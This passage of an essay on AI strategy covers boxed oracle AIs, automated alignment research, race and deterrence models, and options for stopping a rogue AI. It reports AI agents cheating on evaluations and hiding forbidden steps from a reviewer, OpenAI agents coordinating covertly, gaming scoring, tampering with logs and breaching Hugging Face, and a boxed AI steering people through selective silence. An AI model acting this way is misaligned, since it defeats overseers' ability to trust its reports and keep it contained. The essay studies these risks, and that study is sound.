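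But he also considers the system useless. Alice could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, is provable, but Bob doesn't see how the answer would save the world. Alignment researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is coming up with it. He estimates that such a box would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's research by only a week or a month. An AI that could also suggest theorems would be much more helpful, but its suggestions could influence how people design the next AI.

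### Getting whole designs out of the box

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a response to Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, tries to get more out of a box like Alice's. People write an exact specification, such as one for a piece of software, and ask the AI yes-or-no questions about it. They first ask whether any program shorter than a million bits meets the specification and, if so, whether one shorter than half a million does. About 20 such questions are enough to find the shortest length. They then ask whether a qualifying program of that length starts with a 0, and continue bit by bit. If several programs qualify, they take the first in alphabetical order, so the AI can't choose which one they receive. Getting a million-bit program this way takes about a million questions.

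The AI can prove a "yes" by showing the checker a program that works. A "no" is harder to prove, because it means no such program exists. The post suggests interactive proofs for this case, in which the checker asks a series of partly random questions and almost always catches a false claim. This lets a checker with modest computing power verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes extremely long.

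According to the post, the box could clearly help design software and hardware and prove theorems, but this would probably not be pivotal. Designing nanotechnology, machines built from individual molecules, would be pivotal if anyone could specify mathematically what they wanted. That is a big condition, because the checker only guarantees that a design meets the specification. If people forget to rule out some dangerous behaviour, the first design in alphabetical order may have it.

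The AI can also decline to answer. If it could prove the answers to ten questions, it could choose among 1,024 patterns of answers and silence. People would then pursue whichever plans its answers made possible, so it might steer them without lying. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests comparing several AIs, or deciding in advance what to ask after each possible response, but says neither is likely to be a complete solution.

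### What computability theory rules out

*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes applying proofs much more widely. An AI would have to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and cheap, reliable hardware would check the proof, whether or not the AI was aligned. The doubtful claim is that people can model physical and even social systems precisely enough for this to work. For example, a proof that a bridge will stand is unreliable if the model behind it omits wind.

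Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that there is a more basic limit. They considered a procedure that could take any program and any input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people. Their proof that no such procedure exists goes as follows:

1. Suppose the procedure exists.
2. Take any program that can't affect the outside world, and write a second program that runs it and then, if it ever finishes, harms people.
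3. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one finishes.
4. The procedure could therefore tell us whether any program finishes or runs forever.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

They then assumed that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and concluded that nobody can compute whether it is safe.

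The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that developers need to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. The paper adds that a real AI may still be hard to predict simply because it is so complex.

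Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with a small rate of error. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "not sure". A cautious project could run only the systems it had proved harmless. This would be safe, but the project would probably reject many harmless and useful systems too.

To show how hard such checks are, Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers, very simple programs that do as much as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all. In 2021, about 40 candidates with only five internal states were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since given a computer-checked proof of whether each of 181,385,789 five-state programs stops. It defines the winner as the program that runs for the most steps, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues defined it as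 the one that writes the most symbols.

So a problem can be unsolvable in general and still be solvable in every case someone cares about. But this was the first result of its kind in over 40 years, and it was about machines whose full description fits on one line. Nobody has come close to proving that a modern AI system, with its billions of parameters, is safe.

### Is there really no weak pivotal act?

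Yudkowsky's 2022 list makes the broader claim that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one an AI could carry out while too weak to be dangerous. The other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the project trying to stop them, so stopping them takes an AI strong enough to be dangerous.

He also argues that developers can't train an AI to burn every GPU by letting it fail a thousand times, as they could with a small, safe task. The AI's good behaviour would have to carry over from safe practice to a dangerous task it had never performed. He denies, too, that an AI could produce a world-saving plan that people could fully check before using it.

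In an online discussion of the list, one reader doubted that anyone could be so sure, since it is hard to prove a negative. Another supported Yudkowsky, arguing that the careful laboratory is also an AI laboratory with plans, so an AI that can disrupt rival laboratories' plans can probably disrupt its makers' plans too, and take over their data centre.

That argument is convincing if the act uses force, because a system that can break into every well-defended data centre in the world can probably escape from its own. It is much less convincing for acts that other developers would accept, such as giving them a cheap way to make their AI safe.

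Even a weak AI could do things that people can't do now. Ten thousand AI researchers, each no cleverer than a graduate student, would do over 800 years of work in a month. In a contest, rivals could cancel out this advantage by using the same AI, but the advantage would remain in work on a problem that everyone wants solved.

For acts without force, Yudkowsky's argument is therefore mostly an inference from a failed search, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose, with invented figures, that you first put the chance that a weak pivotal act existed at 30 per cent. If the search had a 50 per cent chance of finding any act that existed, its failure would lower your estimate to about 18 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, your estimate would fall to about 4 per cent. In 2022 nobody could properly test one of the most obvious candidates, which is to have AI do alignment research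 and let people check it.

### AI as an alignment researcher

Anthropic has since run such tests. In one, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stood in for people who supervise an AI cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

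*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI researchers on ten known alignment problems, including deception, privacy violations and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. They shared their results so each could build on the others' work.

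The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. It combined three to five tests so that a method that failed to improve on any one of them scored zero overall. The AI researchers never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

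Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the automated researchers didn't know about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, it did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. On average, the AI closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had only one attempt, while the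 AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with somewhat noisy scores.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This resembles the staged take-off that many people hope for, in which each AI helps align the next. But Opus 4.8 was only two points ahead of its trainer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so this was a small step. The score also came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to get Opus 4.8 to do better on, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

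### How much of this research can people check?

People can check this kind of research without trusting the AI that did it, by running the method again and testing the model on new questions. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they are easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like this "crisp", as opposed to "fuzzy" tasks, where reasonable experts can disagree about whether an answer is good.

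Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't directly observe whether a model will misbehave after its release, which is what they most want to know. They have to infer it from tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker systems. An AI might argue from this evidence that a new system is safe, and people might miss a mistake in the argument. Anthropic also warns that AI could eventually produce an "alien science" that people find very hard to verify.

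Even in these simple experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the AI cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, it resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The monitor was another AI that could read the reasoning behind each attempt, and Anthropic cautions that future models may reveal less. If a project tried 100,000 methods with the same rate of cheating, a monitor that caught 99 per cent of the cheats would still miss about 24.

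These experiments weaken the claim that a fairly safe AI can't do useful alignment work, but they don't show that the work would be pivotal. A careless developer could ignore the new methods, though cost is less of an obstacle when an AI researcher costs about $4 an hour. A bigger worry is that some failures may first appear in systems stronger than any that exist today. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a test to measure improvement, and nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of.

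### Demonstrations and treaty inspections

A contained AI could instead be used to convince governments of the danger, as Critch suggested. If independent engineers watch an AI break into a replica network, they don't need to trust the AI or its makers to believe that it has this ability. But they can't tell from this whether a later system would use the ability against people.

The makers could ask the AI to argue that case, but a very persuasive AI might convince people whether or not it was right. It would be safer to let the AI show what it can do and leave the argument to people. Either way, the demonstration won't stop anyone unless governments act on it.

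AI could also help verify a treaty. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, it might write monitoring software for chips and a proof that the software reveals how much a chip is used and nothing else. The United States and China could each check the proof with their own program, without trusting the AI or each other. The proof would cover only the software, so inspectors would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

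An AI could also search satellite images for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit every site it reported, but they couldn't easily check for sites it had left out. The AI could therefore keep a data centre hidden by deliberately not reporting it, much as the AI in the box could withhold a proof. Using several independently built systems would reduce this danger, unless they all had the same flaw.

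I think treaty inspection is the safest of these candidates, because the AI would need only modest abilities and people could check much of its output. But inspection would be decisive only if governments already wanted a treaty and mainly lacked a way to verify it.

### The Hugging Face incident

All these plans depend on keeping the AI contained, which OpenAI failed to do when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

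OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents running in separate test environments communicated through an unauthorised channel. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

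OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. But OpenAI itself found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. It had also missed several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

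In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal view that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. Anthropic has disclosed a milder problem with its own models, which is that Claude can cheat on tests by extracting the answers from a remote server.

### Would a purpose-built facility do better?

OpenAI did not design its test environment to hold a superintelligence. The environment shared infrastructure with other systems, and the test was about finding and exploiting security flaws. A purpose-built facility could have its own computers and power supply, and no connection to the outside, so the incident doesn't show that an AI could escape from one.

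Some of the lessons still apply. The agents seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than freedom, so an AI may attack a barrier even if it has no particular interest in the world outside. Keeping the agents in separate environments didn't stop them from cooperating, so a facility's operators can't assume that a thousand AIs will act independently because they are kept apart. And stronger barriers don't help if the staff overlook warning signs, which is more likely when they are hurrying to stay ahead of a rival.

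Cutting off AI researchers' internet access might hinder their work less than one would expect. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with parts of the set-up removed. Without internet access, the AI researchers did about as well as before. Without a prepared survey of earlier research, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Without the forum where they shared results, it fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive, but a sealed facility with a good library might be able to do useful research.

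The forum is harder to replace safely, because communication between agents helps research but also helped OpenAI's agents coordinate their attack. The staff could have a monitor check every message, though this would slow the work and the monitor might miss something.

A sealed facility also has to let its results out for them to change anything. Suppose its AI develops a new training method with a hidden flaw that makes the systems trained with it disloyal. The method passes every test, and the staff take it to another laboratory and use it to train a much stronger AI. The flaw has then left the facility, even though the first AI never broke through a barrier.

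## How would rivals respond?

Even a project with a long lead and a well-contained AI could fail because of what its rivals do. They might drop their precautions to catch up, sabotage the project, or go to war over it. They might also slow down if they trusted the leader to do the same.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams cut corners on safety to win. Each team has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

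Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Going just below that gives the rival an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). So the rival has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing first place, so its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

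A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With that lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. A leader that tried for 0.7 at that level of enmity would lose, because the rival could overtake it with safety just under 0.5. The rival would prefer to do so, since it could expect almost 0.5 from overtaking and only 0.42 from letting the leader win. The leader can choose complete safety and still win only when enmity is 0.2 or less.

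Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous and, more surprisingly, so does information. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
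| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose one level of safety for every possibility, but learning that it is weak, or only just ahead, gives it a reason to take more risks. Adding teams makes the race safer in only one case, when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams are then the only ones that cut corners, and they are less likely to win against many others.

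The result about information counts against inspections, because inspectors would tell each side how close the other is. But the calculation assumes that the teams cannot agree to stop cutting safety to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Inspections could be worth the added risk if they made an agreement possible.

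### What an announced plan does to the race

The model does not cover pivotal acts, but it is easy to apply to them. A company may lose customers if its competitor sells a safe AI, but it may lose everything it has built if the competitor destroys its chips. A government facing the same threat may fear for its country's independence. Announcing a decisive act therefore raises enmity.

If enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has to cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The leader would need twice the lead to get its safety back to 0.5. Critch warned that hostile intentions make other developers take more risks, and in this model this happens even if everyone stays calm and calculates correctly.

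A secret plan has no such effect until it leaks. A promise to share the benefits, like the ones Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose, could reduce enmity if rivals believe it. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The model also leaves out attacks. Rivals in the model can only race, so a longer lead never makes the leader less safe. A government too far behind to catch up might use force instead, in which case a longer lead could make the project more dangerous for everyone.

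### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts two assumptions behind the case for a state-led race and argues that they make racing a mistake. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states act rationally, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. These assumptions provide much of the reason to race, but they also make a race extremely dangerous.

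The first danger is war. Nuclear powers rely on being able to retaliate after an attack, and a superintelligence that could prevent retaliation would leave them defenceless. A rival might therefore attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. It might bet that the United States would not start a full nuclear war in response.

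Katzke and Futerman see three ways for an American project to avoid this danger, none of them promising:

- Its rivals have not realised what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The project stays secret. This is unlikely, because other countries can watch its buildings, energy use, suppliers and researchers.
- Its rivals think they can still win. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

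Security tight enough to stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research would also give them more reason to attack, and moving everything to one guarded site would make an attack easier. In one war game about such a race, the players who fell behind regularly started a direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players don't have to live with the consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would worsen existing tensions, making a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

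The second danger is losing control of the AI. To defeat every army and every other AI, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

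In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

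The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would not race. If it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff low by assuming that states want security more than dominance and understand the dangers. Those assumptions may not hold for a president who says that "whoever wins AI wins".

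A state that only wants security may still race out of fear. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Inspections that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

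Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is a smaller problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that look different from ordinary ones, and the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it. The problem would grow if developers learned to train such systems on scattered computers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

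### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to stop each other from building superintelligence, even without a treaty. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI development at Meta. They argue that any such project threatens other states, because everyone is in danger if it loses control of its AI, and its rivals are at its mercy if it keeps control. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

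They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It depends on several conditions:

1. Rivals detect the project in time and can tell it apart from ordinary AI services.
2. They can disrupt it. Spies or hackers might corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, rivals could openly attack its cooling and power systems, and in the end fire missiles at its data centres.
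3. The conflict stays limited. Each side has to know in advance which actions will bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a larger war.

The second and third conditions on their list both involve attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, though the list doesn't include it as a separate condition. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in attacks that look like accidents, because training runs often go wrong anyway and a hidden attack causes less diplomatic trouble. But a project that blames bad luck will try again, without learning that anyone objected. If it suspects sabotage, it may blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

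Hendrycks and colleagues think a project to stage an intelligence explosion would be hard to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. They also don't want states to try to protect such projects. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding about data centres. They also propose building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, which AI systems might carry out, reporting only whether a site complied.

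If they are right, a staged take-off would be an obvious target. A facility that releases nothing, admits no outsiders and uses a huge amount of power looks the same from abroad whether its staff are inspecting an AI or preparing to use it. The project could admit foreign inspectors to reassure its rivals, but the inspectors would also learn how far ahead it was.

### Would the threat work?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives David Abecassis's own view rather than the institute's, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The biggest problem he finds is the red line, the point at which a state should expect an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be noticeable enough to stop.

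Abecassis thinks this is too late and too vague. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software doubles in usefulness every 11 days. If a government spent three months checking what it had seen and deciding what to do, the software would double about eight times in the meantime.

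AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them, and Abecassis points out that the threat isn't credible until somebody can see whether a state has crossed the line.

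He also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers who discover a corrupted model can restore an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other's projects and both carry on more slowly. A delay may not deter a state that thinks it could win permanent security, so its rival would have to threaten wider attacks, which are much more likely to lead to war.

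In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz is more doubtful that governments would act at all. For deterrence to work, each side has to believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously, will attack to prevent it, and will either succeed or start a total war. North Korea got nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb, so leaders could easily persuade themselves that nothing urgent was happening. He still thinks governments should prepare the option to attack.

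Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. He also questions whether states would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures, as does Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that national security officials will understand the stakes. It argues that if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Later events give this some support. The American director of national intelligence now leads the Super Intelligence Force, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But a government that takes the danger seriously may still be unwilling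 to bomb another nuclear power over it.

Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. A country that expects to withstand a rival's AGI has less reason to race or to strike first. MAIM, by contrast, works only if AI projects stay easy to damage. Countries could combine the two approaches by protecting power grids and weapons while leaving the largest training sites exposed, but many defences against hackers would protect the training sites too.

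Abecassis would move the red line back to something easier to see, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. That would give governments more time to react, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits and come close to MIRI's proposed halt.

Sabotage could ruin a staged take-off even if it isn't reliable enough to deter a project. Greenblatt estimates that a leading company would be two to nine months ahead, so an attack that delayed it by three months could erase anywhere from a third of that lead to all of it. If both sides sabotaged each other equally, the leader would stay ahead but would have to spend more of its time repairing damage and looking for traitors.

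### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

In arguing for a large lead, Aschenbrenner assumes that the leader will give some of it up when safety tests look bad. Nobody has tried this in an intelligence explosion, but AI companies made some relevant choices in 2026.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it weakened the promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, because a company that is only just ahead can't take many safety precautions without losing its lead. The new condition is also open to dispute, because someone has to decide whether a lead is significant, and companies keep their best models secret.

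The pauses began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.) OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

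Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity tests, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as their testing and tool use, the Press Trust of India reported. It would resume only once it had additional safeguards it was confident in, and it set no date. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

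Competitors kept releasing models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac. 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a few days after OpenAI's broader pause. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. These releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pauses, because companies prepare new models months in advance.

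OpenAI also imitated some of Anthropic's restraint by matching its promise to admit outside evaluators, which is how a state or company would behave in a trust dilemma. But admitting evaluators slows a company much less than stopping its training would, so it is a fairly easy test of trust.

Since October, Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. By Greenblatt's estimate, six weeks is between about a seventh and two thirds of a leading company's lead. OpenAI's two-week pause in August, which stopped only part of its work, was between a twentieth and a quarter of that lead.

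Companies will accept some delay, at least after their own systems have done something alarming in public. But the staff of a sealed project might have to stop for months over a test result they disagreed about, with a rival close behind and nobody outside aware of the problem.

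## Would a decisive act work, and what would follow it?

Suppose a project avoids all these problems. It is still ahead, no rival has attacked it, and its AI is far more capable than any person and does what its makers ask. The project now has to stop every other dangerous project in the world and keep them stopped. If it manages that, a few people will control the most powerful technology on Earth, and everyone else will have to hope they use it well.

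### What a clever plan can't speed up

In the discussion of Critch's first essay, an engineer objected that pivotal acts depend less on intelligence than on time and resources. In the engineer's experience, thinking of a solution was less than 1 per cent of the work on a new system. The rest went into building it, finding out why it didn't work and building it again.

The engineer's main example was tiny robots that melt chips. An AI might design them quickly, but people would then have to build the machines that make the robots before making the robots themselves. Even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. If the design needed three rounds of parts, the project could spend up to 45 weeks waiting for deliveries, which is longer than the nine months at the top of Greenblatt's range for a leading company's lead. An AI that simulated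 everything perfectly would still depend on technicians who sometimes connect a wire to the wrong pin. It also couldn't hack into a factory and make whatever it liked, because no factory runs entirely without people, and switching to a new product requires changing the machines.

Another commenter replied that living things copy themselves from simple, common ingredients, and that machines designed by an AI might do the same. The engineer agreed that this would solve most of the problem, but only after somebody had built the first self-copying machine.

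A superintelligence could therefore supply designs, software and arguments almost immediately, but it would have to wait for physical parts, and it couldn't send a command to a computer with no outside connection. Its fast options would be hacking and persuasion. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and that most have served only tactical ends. He expects AI to change some of the reasons for this more than others. Software also rarely destroys hardware, and a company can restore its data from offline backups.

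These objections are weaker against a state. The engineer assumed that the project would have to hide an unusual new factory from its own government, its competitors and its employees' friends. A government could build the factory openly or on a military site, but it would still have to wait for the parts.

### Why stopping most projects isn't enough

A project trying to stop all the others doesn't have an attacker's usual advantage, because it has to succeed everywhere. Suppose there are 50 dangerous projects, and its AI has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest. The chance of stopping them all is about 8 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, the AI would need a chance of about 99.8 per cent against each one.

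What survives a decisive act matters as much as how much survives. A project left with 1 per cent of its computers would need 25 years to repeat a training run that used to take three months. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, though, it could wait four years and then finish the run in about 19 months. A surviving copy of a trained AI would help the project more, because it wouldn't have to train the AI again. Running a few copies would take far fewer chips than training did, and those copies could help the project rebuild.

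So the project would have to find nearly all the chips or nearly all the copies. Chips are probably the better target, because they are bulky and very few factories make the best ones, while anyone can hide a copy on a few hard drives. But companies keep spare chips in storage, where an attack over a network can't reach them.

A superintelligence may have means that its critics can't foresee, so a decisive act shouldn't be called impossible. But that possibility is a poor basis for a plan, because the makers can't know in advance that such means exist and couldn't easily check a method they had never imagined and might not understand. The engineer doubted that any amount of intelligence would remove limits such as energy and delivery times. A rival with an AI only a few months behind might also find unexpected means.

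### RAND's study of the last resorts

A related problem is how to stop a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is a preliminary study of three options that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. It covers only emergencies so extreme that people might accept enormous damage.

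One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings and modern equipment offer some protection and the only real test would be to do it. The pulses might harm people more than the AI, by destroying the power and communications people need to fight back. Other nuclear powers would have trouble telling the explosions from the start of a nuclear war.

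Another option, shutting down the internet, would be very hard to do completely, and a capable AI might find other ways to communicate. A shutdown would also disrupt essential services and leave people to organise their response without the internet. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI programs are more likely to work, although they remain speculative. Some would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others would find and delete it. Their owners could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But a program with enough restrictions to keep it under human control might lose to an AI that had none.

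Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't reliably resolve a crisis, so preventing one is essential, and that governments should coordinate and plan in advance.

A pivotal act would be easier in some ways than the task Vermeer studied. Its targets would include a handful of large data centres, which might be stopped by local measures such as cutting the power. Vermeer left those measures out because he wanted options with global reach. The project would also have a superintelligence to help it. But stopping open-weight models that thousands of people have downloaded would be much closer to Vermeer's task, and the measures that reach every computer in the world also do the most harm to everyone else.

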